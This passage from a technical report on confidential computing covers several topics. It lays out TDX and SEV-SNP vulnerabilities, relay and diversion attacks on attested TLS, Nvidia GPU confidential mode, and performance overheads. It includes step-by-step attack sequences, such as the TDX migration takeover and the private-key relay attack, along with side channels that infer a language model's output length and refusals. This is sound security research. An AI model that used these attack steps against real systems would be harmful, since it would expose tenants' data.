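They found five vulnerabilities. Four could leak the TDX module's own memory, including up to 8 kilobytes of its stack in one case. The fifth, CVE-2025-30513, let a malicious hypervisor take over a confidential VM during migration:

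1. The receiving hypervisor starts to import the VM's settings, which have debug mode off, and uses interrupts to make the TDX module pause.
2. During the pause, it asks the module to set up the same VM as a new one, with debug mode on and another setting deliberately invalid.
3. The module rejects the request, but it has already turned on debug mode and doesn't turn it off again.
4. The hypervisor resumes the import, and the module doesn't recheck the setting.

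In debug mode, the hypervisor can read the key that encrypts the migration data and use it to obtain the VM's memory. The operator can do this with one server by starting a migration from the machine to itself, never finishing it, and continuing to read memory while the VM runs.

Intel fixed the flaw by adding a state that blocks the request in step 2 once an import has begun. The fix first appeared in versions 1.5.24 or 1.5.25, depending on the platform, and 2.0.14. Google found no evidence that anyone had used the vulnerabilities against its customers. The flaw affects only VMs that permit migration, so a hospital that doesn't need migration can refuse any server whose attestation report shows it enabled.

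The reviewers also reported several bugs that Intel doesn't consider vulnerabilities. For example, a hypervisor can crash the TDX module by altering a data structure at the wrong moment. Intel won't fix this, because a malicious host could just as easily switch off the server.

### The patching record

Both companies released most of their fixes before the attacks became public.

| Flaw | Fixes for server processors | Public disclosure |
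|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Microcode from July 14, 2025 | January 15, 2026 |
| TDX 1.5 vulnerabilities | September to December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Fabricked | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | April 14, 2026 |
| BreakFAST | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | May 12, 2026 |
| Staleus | November 26 to December 15, 2025 | June 9, 2026 |
| Mior | SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026; platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

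AMD learned of Fabricked in August 2025 and of BreakFAST and Staleus in September, and had fixes ready within about four months. It has also patched a flaw outside its threat model as an extra precaution. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes this flaw, which requires physical access to exploit and could let an attacker run code on the PSP.

These are the dates on which AMD and Intel released the fixes. Operators may install them much later, and an operator who wants to attack its tenants has no reason to install them at all. Debian's *CVE-2025-0033* lists RMPocalypse as fixed in the Linux distribution's development branches, in a package whose version number is dated November 18, 2026, more than a year after the attack became public. The same page still lists the stable releases as vulnerable. Operators can also get the fix from their server's manufacturer, so the page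 doesn't show how many servers remain exposed.

Severity scores can also mislead tenants. AMD rated Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, and StackWarp 3.2 on one version of the scale and 4.6 on another, although both can defeat SEV-SNP's protection. The scale gives lower scores to attacks that require administrator privileges. This suits an ordinary server, whose administrator is trusted, but the hospital rents a confidential VM because it doesn't want to trust the operator. A security team that prioritizes "high" and "critical" flaws could leave these two until last.

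### Unsound designs or immature implementations?

The case that the design itself is unsound is strongest for AMD. XCA, the ETH Zurich team's website on attacks that corrupt the interconnect, points out that AMD built the Infinity Fabric for machines whose BIOS and hypervisor were trusted. SEV-SNP treated this software as untrusted but still let it change the interconnect's configuration. That configuration involves dozens of components, and the team argues that nobody can test every interaction or formally verify the whole system. Mior supports this view because it again redirected the PSP's writes during start-up, without relying on the flaw that AMD had fixed after Fabricked.

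These flaws may reflect immaturity, because each has a specific cause, such as a missing lock or a misplaced check, and updates can fix it on existing servers. By contrast, no update can stop current memory encryption from being deterministic. RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior also had to corrupt the RMP to bypass its checks, which suggests that the checks work when the table is intact. The most serious flaw in the TDX review was in code for a new feature, where bugs are common. Internal and outside audits are still finding flaws on AMD's side too. AMD (2026) listed several in a February bulletin, including one in an on-chip debug interface that it rated 8.7.

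SEV-SNP's rule about who may use each page has held up well, but AMD enforces it through hardware that an attacker can partly configure. The PSP can check only the settings that AMD knows to be dangerous, and researchers have repeatedly found others. More patches of this kind will probably leave other flaws in place. It would be better for trusted firmware to set and lock every security-relevant route before untrusted code runs, though AMD would then have to support each manufacturer's motherboard layout itself.

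TDX has fewer published attacks of this kind, but this is only weak evidence that it is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's interconnect too, but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. AMD publishes more documentation and firmware code, which helped the researchers find its flaws. Until outsiders can examine MCHECK as closely as they have examined the PSP, the hospital has no good way to tell whether Intel's platform checks are stronger or just less studied.

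## What remote attestation proves

DDRop and Mior both produced false attestation reports, but the hospital also has to be careful with genuine ones. In 2026, researchers showed that a client can check a genuine report from one server and then encrypt its data to another.

### One attestation, step by step

The hospital and the model server communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that protects most web traffic. Each connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The server normally presents a certificate, a signed statement that its public key belongs to a particular website. In attested TLS, the server also presents an attestation report.

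Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, in *TLS and TEEs*, explain how their confidential computing platform, Cocos AI, does this. Applied to the hospital example on an SEV-SNP server, the steps are:

1. The hospital's software sends the server a challenge, which is a fresh 64-byte random number.
2. The model server creates a new key pair for this connection, calculates *D* = SHA3-512(public key ‖ challenge) and asks the PSP for a report containing *D*.
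3. The PSP adds the launch measurement, the firmware versions and settings such as whether the host may use debug mode. It signs all of this with a key unique to the chip.
4. The server puts the report inside its certificate and sends it to the hospital.
5. The hospital's software checks the chain of signatures. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key, which signed the report.
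6. The software calculates *D* again from its own challenge and the public key it received. If the result matches, the report is new and refers to that public key.
7. The software compares the measurement, versions and settings with the values it expects.

On TDX, the quoting enclave signs the report, and the certificate chain leads through the server's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to Intel. If every check passes, the hospital sends the patient record.

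These checks take noticeable time. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) quotes measurements by Markus Rudy, who works on a system called Contrast. An SEV-SNP server typically took 140 milliseconds to complete the handshake and send its report, and a TDX server took 1,020. Checking the TDX report took another 340 milliseconds.

The hospital can run the checks itself or pay a verification service. Unmitigated Risk points out that a customer who lets the cloud provider verify its own servers still trusts the provider. Intel offers a separate service, Trust Authority, to avoid this.

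### What a valid report shows

A valid report shows that someone used a genuine AMD or Intel attestation key to sign the measurements, versions and settings it contains, together with the verifier's challenge. Any further conclusion depends on additional assumptions.

The hospital has to assume that the hardware recorded the true measurement and that the key never left the processor, although TEE.fail extracted such keys from Intel servers. A standard report doesn't show where the server is, who owns it or who can open its case. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe.

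The report also describes the system only at the moment of signing, as Sardar notes. If an intruder takes over the model server a minute later, the hospital still has a valid report. Even a new report would reveal only changes that the system measures.

### Diversion attacks

In a diversion attack, someone who controls the network sends a client's connection to a different server that runs the same software in a TEE. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) identifies this weakness in Intel's RA-TLS protocol and in a proposed internet standard. Both replaced the ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, so the client learned what software was running but not whose server it was.

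The other server could be a machine in an attacker's home with an interposer attached, as described earlier. Its measurement is correct and its report is genuine, so the hospital accepts it. One compromised TEE anywhere in the world therefore threatens every client that relies on these protocols.

Checking an ordinary certificate as well makes diversion harder, because the attacker's server would also need the private key for the company's website. But the hospital must confirm that both checks apply to the same machine, because a valid identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints, according to *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026).

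### Relay attacks and the seven binding methods

In a relay attack, the attacker passes the hospital's challenge to the real model server and presents that server's report as its own. The hospital verifies the real server but encrypts its records for the attacker's machine, which does not need a TEE.

To prevent this, the attestation report has to contain something that ties it to the connection. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet tested seven candidates with ProVerif, a tool that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They had already corrected the model to exclude diversion. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

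In the table, the TLS nonce is a random number that every client sends in an ordinary handshake, and the early exporter is a value that TLS can derive from the client's first message.

| Value in the report | Systems named as using it |
|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Client's attestation challenge | None |
| Early exporter | None |
| Server's public key | None |
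| Challenge and early exporter | None |
| Challenge and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
| Challenge, public key and early exporter | An early draft of an internet standard |

A nonce or challenge alone is easy to relay. The attacker copies the number into its own request to the real server, and the report that comes back contains the right number. Adding the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker must also steal the matching private key:

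1. The hospital connects to the attacker's machine, which forwards the challenge to the real model server.
2. The real server creates a key pair and returns a report that covers its public key and the challenge.
3. The attacker steals the private key from the server's memory.
4. The attacker uses that key to complete its own handshake with the hospital and presents the real report.
5. Every check passes, and the hospital encrypts its records to the attacker's machine.

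Miladinovic and colleagues accept this analysis but stress that the attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. That is a serious obstacle, particularly in Cocos AI, which creates a new key for every connection. The attacker would have to steal the key before the hospital's software timed out. The attacker would have much longer if the server created a single key at startup.

Still, earlier sections described several ways to extract such keys, and the attacker may not need any of them. *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) gives the example of a memory bug in the server's own software. A poor source of random numbers could also make the key predictable. Sardar and colleagues cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The PSP would not detect this, because it copies *D* into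 the report without checking how the guest made the key.

### Affected systems and responses

The best-known vulnerability entry, CVE-2026-33697, covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both SEV-SNP and TDX (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-33697*, 2026). Some press coverage, such as SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), mentions it alongside Meta and Contrast, which makes it seem broader than it is.

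The vulnerability in Contrast has its own entry, CVE-2026-100835, which OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) rates as critical. Earlier that month, Sardar and colleagues still considered both Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attack, but it had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

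Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. CVE-2026-33697 supports this because it affected every implementation they examined that attests during the handshake. Its higher severity score (7.5, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked and 4.0 for Staleus) is poor evidence because, as noted earlier, the scale marks down attacks that need administrator privileges.

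Developers responded in different ways. Cocos AI published an advisory in March 2026 and planned to tie its reports more closely to the handshake. In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium's project was archived, and one proposed standard was withdrawn by its authors. In September, Privasys, another vendor, stopped using attestation during the handshake.

Van Lare (2026), writing for the vendor Anjuna in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, replied that the flaw is in the protocol, not in the hardware or remote attestation itself. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving it a shared secret if it passes, and using that secret to set up the connection. This would suit links between the company's own servers. But the hospital's computers would also need the secret, and the binding problem would remain because the secret's first delivery would still have to reach the right TEE.

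### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend sending the report after the handshake, when the two sides already share a secret that can go into it. TLS usually creates this secret with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. For public numbers *g* and *p*, the client chooses a secret *x* and sends *g*ˣ mod *p*, while the server chooses *y* and sends *g*ʸ mod *p*. Both can then calculate

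*S* = *g*ˣʸ mod *p*.

With *g* = 5 and *p* = 23, suppose the hospital chooses 6, the attacker 13 and the real server 15. The hospital and the attacker share the secret 5⁷⁸ mod 23 = 18. The attacker and the real server share 5¹⁹⁵ mod 23 = 7. The real server requests a report containing a value derived from 7, but the hospital expects a value derived from 18 and rejects the report. Real TLS uses much larger numbers and also mixes the handshake messages into the derived value.

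A stolen private key no longer helps the attacker, because the software in the TEE requests reports only for its own connections. An attacker who can read the connection's encryption keys from memory, or control that software, can still succeed.

Sending the report after the handshake isn't enough on its own. Kolga and Albers describe a Google Cloud system that does this but normally ties the report only to the server's public key. They therefore protect the private key by storing it in a more privileged part of the confidential VM, where the model server can use it to sign but can't read it. An intruder in the model server could still request signatures. They offer a stronger option that binds the report to each connection's secret.

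The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a working group on the problem. The group's charter forbids changes to TLS itself and calls for formal analysis while the group writes its specification. Attestation after the handshake fits these limits, and Sardar lists Google, Microsoft and SCONE as already using it.

It also creates a new risk, because the encrypted connection works before the client has checked the report. According to minutes in IETF's *SEAT*, Paul Wouters asked how to stop an application from using the connection too early. The hospital's software needs to hold back every patient record until the check passes.

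### Revoking trust

When researchers find a flaw, verifiers have to stop accepting the affected machines. On TDX, the verifier uses data from Intel to assign each platform a status, such as "UpToDate". On SEV-SNP, the customer typically sets minimum firmware versions in its own policy. Both approaches also rely on lists of revoked certificates, but no one can revoke a leaked key until someone discovers the leak.

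Vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after disclosure, according to Unmitigated Risk's summary of *SGX.Fail*, a 2022 study of attacks on SGX. One reason to wait is that withdrawing trust immediately would cut off honest customers whose operators had not yet received the fix. But during that time, a dishonest operator can exploit a published flaw on a machine that still passes attestation.

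The same conflict exists today. When researchers disclosed Mior, part of AMD's fix was not yet available. A hospital that required the complete fix immediately could have lost its service, but waiting would have meant accepting servers that the operator could attack.

Status labels are even less useful for flaws that the manufacturer doesn't intend to fix. The Intel servers in the TEE.fail experiments had the status "UpToDate", and a customer could easily wrongly take this to mean that no known attack works.

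The hospital should therefore set its own minimum versions and deadlines, and repeat the check during long sessions. At the speeds Rudy measured, each TDX check would take about 1.4 seconds. If the hospital checked hourly, it would stop using a server within about an hour of a policy change that rejected it.

### Logs of approved software

The hospital needs a trustworthy expected value to compare a measurement with. Unmitigated Risk describes the lack of such values as the main reason an older technology, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), never had the security impact its designers wanted. The chip could record what software a computer had started, but nobody maintained the lists of correct values at scale.

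The TPM combines measurements in a chain,

*R*new = Hash(*R*old ‖ measurement),

so a change to any component changes the final value. If one register covers the firmware, boot loader, kernel and startup files, and each has three approved versions, there are 3⁴ = 81 correct values. Standard formats for publishing such values exist, but Unmitigated Risk reports that few vendors use them.

A transparency log is a public record that a company can add entries to but can't secretly remove them from. Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute in such a log, and its devices communicate only with servers whose measurements appear there. If the model company did the same, any special build it gave the hospital to copy records would have to appear in the log, though someone would still have to examine the entry to discover the copying.

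Reproducible builds make that examination possible. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program, so an auditor can confirm that the code they read produces the measurement in the log. A model company that didn't want to publish its code could show it privately to an auditor. Neither method detects a flaw the auditor missed, and neither applies easily to the weights, because repeating a large training run is expensive and may not give exactly the same numbers.

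### Evidence of location

Location evidence addresses diversion more directly. Sakurai argues that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine where physical attacks are feasible. This argument assumes the TEE withstands software attacks, which the previous section gives reason to doubt. The processor certificates described earlier can exclude unknown machines, and Sakurai expects them to mitigate relay attacks too.

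This evidence is about who controls the machine, and the hospital infers the machine's location from it. Sardar and colleagues question how a client would obtain a legitimate list of processor identifiers. Sakurai would let the organization running the server sign the identifiers, while *Proof of Cloud* relies on the cloud provider. Either way, the hospital has to trust someone to keep attackers away from the hardware.

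### Attesting properties of a model

A hash of the weights can show that the server loaded the right file, but the hospital may want to know how the company made or tested the model. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to attest such properties without revealing the weights or training data. The company could show, for example, that it fine-tuned a particular base model on an approved dataset, or that the model reached a certain score on a medical test.

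The software runs the training or test in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 GPU. It hashes the inputs beforehand and the results afterward, combines these hashes with evidence from the GPU, and places them in a TDX report. The hospital can check this report later against reference values from a trusted authority, so it doesn't have to be connected during training.

Large datasets complicate this. The Pile, a collection of text for training language models, is over 800 gigabytes, and training software usually reads records in random order from a disk that the host controls. An ordinary hash would depend on the order, so the researchers use a multiset hash, which gives the same result in any order. In a simplified version that adds the records' hashes, records with hashes 17, 42 and 8 always give 67. If the host changes the second record so that its hash becomes 43, the total becomes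 68 and the check fails.

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They also verified the protocol with Tamarin, another formal analysis tool. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks, and assumes the TDX module and GPU work correctly. An operator who could forge a TDX report with DDRop could therefore forge these properties too.

The properties are also only as useful as the data and tests they are based on. A high score on a medical test would not rule out the poisoned drug advice from the earlier example, because the test might not cover that drug. But evidence linking the weights to a particular dataset would let an auditor search that dataset for the poisoned records, which a hash of the weights alone would not.

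## Extending the protected boundary to GPUs

A confidential VM can safely use an untrusted disk or network card because it encrypts the data first, and the device only has to store or deliver it. But a GPU has to compute with the data, so, as Gu and colleagues explain, code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works. In the hospital example, this plaintext includes the patient records, the model's weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes from each prompt.

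On an ordinary server, an administrator can access the GPU's memory and control registers over PCIe, and someone with a device on that link can record the traffic. Before confidential GPUs were common, researchers had shown that they could reconstruct neural networks by spying on memory and PCIe traffic. A model company could keep everything on the CPU, but a large model would then be too slow to serve many users.

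### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

Nvidia divides the security work among several small processors on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks other firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the GPU and takes commands from the driver. A third processor, SEC2, checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes memory. Copy engines encrypt or decrypt data as they move it in and out of the GPU. Nvidia has published few details, so Gu and colleagues worked out much of this from patents, open-source driver code and experiments on an H100.

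The GPU starts as follows:

1. The host switches on confidential mode and resets the GPU. This activates a firewall that blocks the host from most control registers and from a protected region of GPU memory.
2. The FSP starts from code built into the chip and verifies its own firmware.
3. Nvidia's driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, supplies firmware for the GSP. The FSP checks Nvidia's signature before the GSP runs it.
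4. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. On an H100 they derive 44 session keys from it: 32 for the copy engines, 6 for the GSP and 6 for SEC2.
5. Software in the confidential VM requests an attestation report from the GPU and checks it. If the report passes, the software marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it.

The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records covering its firmware and configuration. The checking software compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes, and uses an Nvidia service to check whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked. The hospital has to attest the confidential VM first, because a malicious VM could skip the GPU check. The hospital also needs evidence that the GPU belongs to that VM, since TEE.fail passed a check with a genuine report from a GPU in another computer.

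To test the firewall, Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register positions on an H100 from the host. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 positions still returned values. Nvidia has not documented what most registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why the host needs access to the ones that returned values.

### Moving data between the CPU and the GPU

On Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, the GPU cannot read the confidential VM's private memory. Data passes through a staging buffer, which Nvidia calls a bounce buffer, in memory that the host can also read. A patient record takes this route:

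1. Software in the confidential VM encrypts the record with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the staging buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe.
3. The copy engine checks that nobody has altered it, then decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The GPU processes the record, and the answer returns the same way.

The encryption is AES-GCM. It protects against replay using a counter that the VM and the GPU each keep separately, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The protected region can cover about 90% of GPU memory. Once a program on the GPU uses this region, the hardware blocks it from accessing memory outside the region, so a faulty program can't write the patient's record somewhere the host could read it.

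Blackwell, the next generation, can in principle avoid the staging buffer. Under the TDISP standard, the confidential VM checks the GPU and then lets it access private memory directly, while hardware encrypts the PCIe link. The CPU, the GPU, their software and any switch between them must all support this. Most of the benefit is not yet available in practice. According to Gu and colleagues, version 590 of Nvidia's driver supported only staging buffers on both generations, and Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026. Asad and Grunseid also had to use staging buffers in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

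Blackwell's other improvement, already in use, is encrypting traffic over NVLink, the fast connection GPUs use to exchange data. Large models often run on several GPUs, and Hopper leaves their NVLink traffic unencrypted, so an insider who managed to tap it could read activations.

### Dependence on the confidential VM

GPU confidential computing is only as secure as the confidential VM that controls the GPU. The VM holds the prompts before they reach the GPU, runs the driver that negotiates the session keys, and can fully configure the GPU. An attacker who takes over the VM can read the keys or request the data from the GPU.

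The attacks in earlier sections therefore matter just as much on a GPU server. DDRop and Mior both let an attacker turn on debug mode in a confidential VM and read its memory, which would include the GPU's session keys. Leaks such as TDXRay's require less access. Forged CPU attestation is equally damaging, because it would let an operator present a VM that never checked its GPU.

### Unencrypted GPU memory

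Nvidia protects the memory inside a confidential GPU with the firewall alone. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) being in the same sealed package as the processor. To read the memory physically, an attacker would have to open the package and probe extremely dense wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip. Nvidia considers such attacks impractical and excludes them from its threat model.

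Some descriptions of the technology are misleading about whether data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that it does, but their benchmark took the security guarantees as given. Gu and colleagues' account is more reliable because they studied the design itself.

The argument for leaving HBM unencrypted is stronger than the one for excluding attacks on server memory, because the TEE.fail interposer needs a memory socket and HBM has none. Leaving HBM unencrypted also clearly benefits speed. Yin and Wang (2026) found in *The Serialized Bridge* that a large matrix multiplication on a Blackwell B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode.

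However, the GPU has no second layer of protection if the first one fails. Someone who taps a server's memory bus gets ciphertext and has to exploit its repetitions, but someone who tapped HBM would read the data directly. The cost of an attack can also fall quickly, as it did for server memory. An attacker could practise on other GPUs and would then need to succeed only once on the right machine to steal a model's weights. The hospital's records are at less risk, because an attacker would have to probe the GPU while it was processing them.

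The argument also doesn't cover every confidential GPU. Yin and Wang tested Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, whose GDDR7 memory chips are soldered to the circuit board next to the GPU, so the wires between them run outside the package. They describe GPU memory in confidential mode as firewalled and unencrypted, without distinguishing between the two types of memory. GDDR7's high speed would make these wires hard to tap, but a sealed package is a stronger obstacle. The model company should ask Nvidia how it protects this memory before putting valuable weights on such a card.

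### The IBM and Ohio State study

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, published the most detailed outside study of the design at the MLSys conference in 2026. They attached one H100 to a confidential VM on an AMD server with SEV-SNP. They intercepted calls to the encryption library and could modify Nvidia's open-source drivers to record what passed between the VM and the GPU. They had no such access to the GPU's firmware or the main part of CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on GPUs.

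They identified six routes that data takes between the VM and the GPU:

| Data path | What it carries | Weakness found |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Requests to manage the GPU | Headers and queue positions are unencrypted, and the host can change them |
| GSP memory transfers | Blocks of memory the driver reads or writes | Timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | The host can see when a new report arrives |
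| Unified memory | Commands that move pages between CPU and GPU | Some queue data is unprotected, but the commands are signed |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to wipe GPU memory | The host can read the commands and alter the signals that report completion |
| CUDA | Weights, prompts, programs and results | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first path has the most serious confirmed weakness. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves the surrounding information in shared memory in plaintext. The researchers found this information easily because it includes an address table whose first entry is the table's own address, so a host can search memory for a page that begins with its own address. The host can then follow the GPU's activity and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands.

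The driver relies on scrubbing signals to determine when the GPU has wiped a block of memory. An altered signal might make the driver treat old data as erased, though Gu and colleagues did not demonstrate this. The signals may be unprotected because SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it.

None of these weaknesses let the researchers read a prompt or steal weights. But the only path they could not inspect was CUDA, which carries the hospital's records and the company's weights. They saw CUDA request session keys and use an encryption library, which suggests that it encrypts this data. Asad and Grunseid found further evidence on a Blackwell GPU, where the library decrypted 8.44 gibibytes while they copied 8.25 gibibytes from the GPU to the CPU. Bulk data therefore seems to be encrypted, but these observations don't show whether CUDA protects all the smaller structures that control a program.

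Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team but don't describe a reply. They note that newer drivers have two separate keys for memory scrubbing instead of reusing another channel's key. The drivers use one to sign commands. The other is still unused, and the researchers think Nvidia may eventually use it to encrypt commands.

### Other attacks in 2026

No attack published in 2026 appears to have broken the hardware boundary of a confidential GPU. This is encouraging, but may partly reflect how little of the system outsiders can examine. The year's GPU attacks exploited either resources that GPUs share or memory errors, as in the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, which the next section covers.

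Song, Cao and colleagues showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) that a tenant can learn how long a language model on another GPU in the same server spends generating an answer. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in the server's main memory and times each read. If the other GPU is writing to many pages of main memory, both GPUs compete for the same memory controller and the attacker's reads slow down. The attacker infers the generation time from how long the slowdown lasts.

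From this, the researchers ranked answers by length with a correlation of 0.99. For models whose refusals are shorter than their normal answers, they could also detect refusals with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy. The full attack worked on about two thirds of newly started victim processes. It requires the victim to send data to main memory continuously, and a typical production setup with short bursts of traffic didn't leak measurably.

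Song and colleagues ran these attacks between ordinary processes, so the results don't show how well the attacks would work against a confidential VM. Encryption wouldn't hide the timing, but staging buffers might weaken the signal, because the slowdown depends on how many different pages the victim uses and the driver may reuse a small set of buffers. An operator can nearly eliminate the signal by placing tenants on separate memory controllers.

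*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes an attack on Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), an Nvidia feature that divides one GPU into partitions. On a Grace Hopper chip, the researchers estimated the length of a prompt in another partition to within 4.6 tokens on average. Nvidia replied that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. The attack breaks the isolation between MIG partitions, which is a separate protection from GPU confidential computing.

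### What confidential mode costs

Asad and Grunseid, of Confidential.ai, measured the overhead of confidential mode by running each workload with and without it on the same server, which had eight Blackwell B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
| Inference on one GPU, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
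| Inference on four GPUs, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, 2,048-token answers | About 3% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, 256-token answers | 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit numbers | 10–13% |
| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit numbers | 24% |

The first two rows are an imperfect comparison because the standard software ran a model with 8 billion parameters and the modified software ran one with 72 billion. A fixed delay matters less for the larger model because each token takes longer. In a separate measurement, however, the modifications also cut the time per token in confidential mode from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

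Almost none of the overhead comes from the calculations themselves. Most of it on a single GPU comes from communication with the CPU. Each time the CPU submits work to the GPU, the encrypted command path adds about 12.3 microseconds. In one test, the server made about 185 submissions for each step of generating text:

185 × 12.3 µs ≈ 2.3 ms.

This matches the measured difference of 2.28 milliseconds per step. Developers can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph, which the CPU launches with one command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the time per step in confidential mode from 2.41 times normal to 1.04 times.

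The other delay on a single GPU comes from copying. An ordinary server prepares the next step while the GPU sends back the previous token. In confidential mode, the server's software has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The software changes move this wait to a separate thread.

With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can't remove. It reduces bandwidth by 10% to 18% and makes short messages between GPUs take about four times as long. It slows training more than inference because the GPUs must combine their results at every training step. Using 8-bit numbers speeds up the calculations but not this communication, which then takes a larger share of the time.

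Other tests show how much the results depend on software. *EnclaveX* reports that an H200 lost 63% of its throughput when it handled one request at a time and 35% when it handled 64 at once. Yin and Wang, of the company Phala, measured losses of 13% to 27% on a B300 in most of their demanding inference tests. In one of these tests, changing a single scheduling option recovered 57% of the loss. The slower RTX Pro 6000 lost only about 10% under a similar load, because communication delays are much the same on both GPUs, so they matter more on the faster one. Yin and Wang had limited time with the B300 and ran most tests once, so small differences in their results mean little.

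The overhead of under 7% that *MemTrust* reports is therefore achievable, but the model company is unlikely to get it with standard software. The hospital's workload may also be one of the harder cases, because a doctor might submit a long record and ask for a short summary, and processing a long prompt on several GPUs creates a lot of NVLink traffic. In one test on four GPUs, with 256-token answers and some of the usual optimizations turned off, the loss grew from 9% with 4,000-token prompts to 14.5% with 32,000-token prompts.

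Moving stored data also adds delay. When Yin and Wang kept part of the KV cache in CPU memory and restored it for each request, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. The same scheduling change reduced it to 413 milliseconds. Keeping the cache on the GPU avoids these transfers. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model into a confidential GPU took 287 seconds with standard software, but only 8.4 seconds with a loader designed for confidential mode.

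### Limits on using several GPUs or part of one

On Hopper, a confidential VM gets either one GPU or all eight in a server, and some cloud services offer only the single-GPU option. Google Cloud, for example, requires a machine with a single H100, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). That GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, which about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each would fill, leaving no space for the KV cache. A larger model has to store its weights at lower precision or run elsewhere.

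Blackwell is more flexible, because the operator of a B300 server can assign groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs to different confidential VMs. Yin and Wang ran two such VMs at once, each with two GPUs, and confirmed that each VM could see only its own GPUs. They did not complete their tests with eight GPUs.

Host software configures the shared switches that connect the GPUs in each group. A tenant can attest the GPUs but can't verify this software or the routes it sets. If NVLink encryption works as intended, an operator who misdirected the traffic would get only ciphertext. Gu and colleagues studied a Hopper GPU, so their work provides no evidence about that encryption.

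Confidential mode is a larger obstacle for models that need more than one server, because it stops GPUs in different servers from exchanging data directly through their network cards. The data instead has to pass through the CPU at each end, over the same slow encrypted path as other transfers. Asad and Grunseid expect TDISP to restore direct exchange once both GPUs and network cards support it.

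Nvidia's current confidential modes also assign each whole GPU to a single VM. This keeps other tenants out of the GPU's caches and memory while the hospital's model is running. But customers who need only a small part of a GPU have to pay for a whole one or accept weaker isolation.

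## Isolation between tenants who share GPUs

Most shared AI infrastructure runs without TEEs. Customers trust the operator and rely on its software and ordinary hardware features to protect them from each other. The hospital would be in this position if the model company rented cheaper capacity without confidential mode. Some of the same risks remain inside a TEE if the company serves several customers from one model server.

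### Ways to share a GPU

A customer who rents a whole machine shares only the network and the building with other customers, but the hardware later passes to another customer. In 2019 the security firm Eclypsium showed on IBM's cloud that a change to a server's management firmware could still be there when the next customer received the server.

With GPU pass-through, several virtual machines run on one server and the hypervisor gives each its own GPU. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of the server's memory each GPU can reach. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own cores and share of memory and cache.

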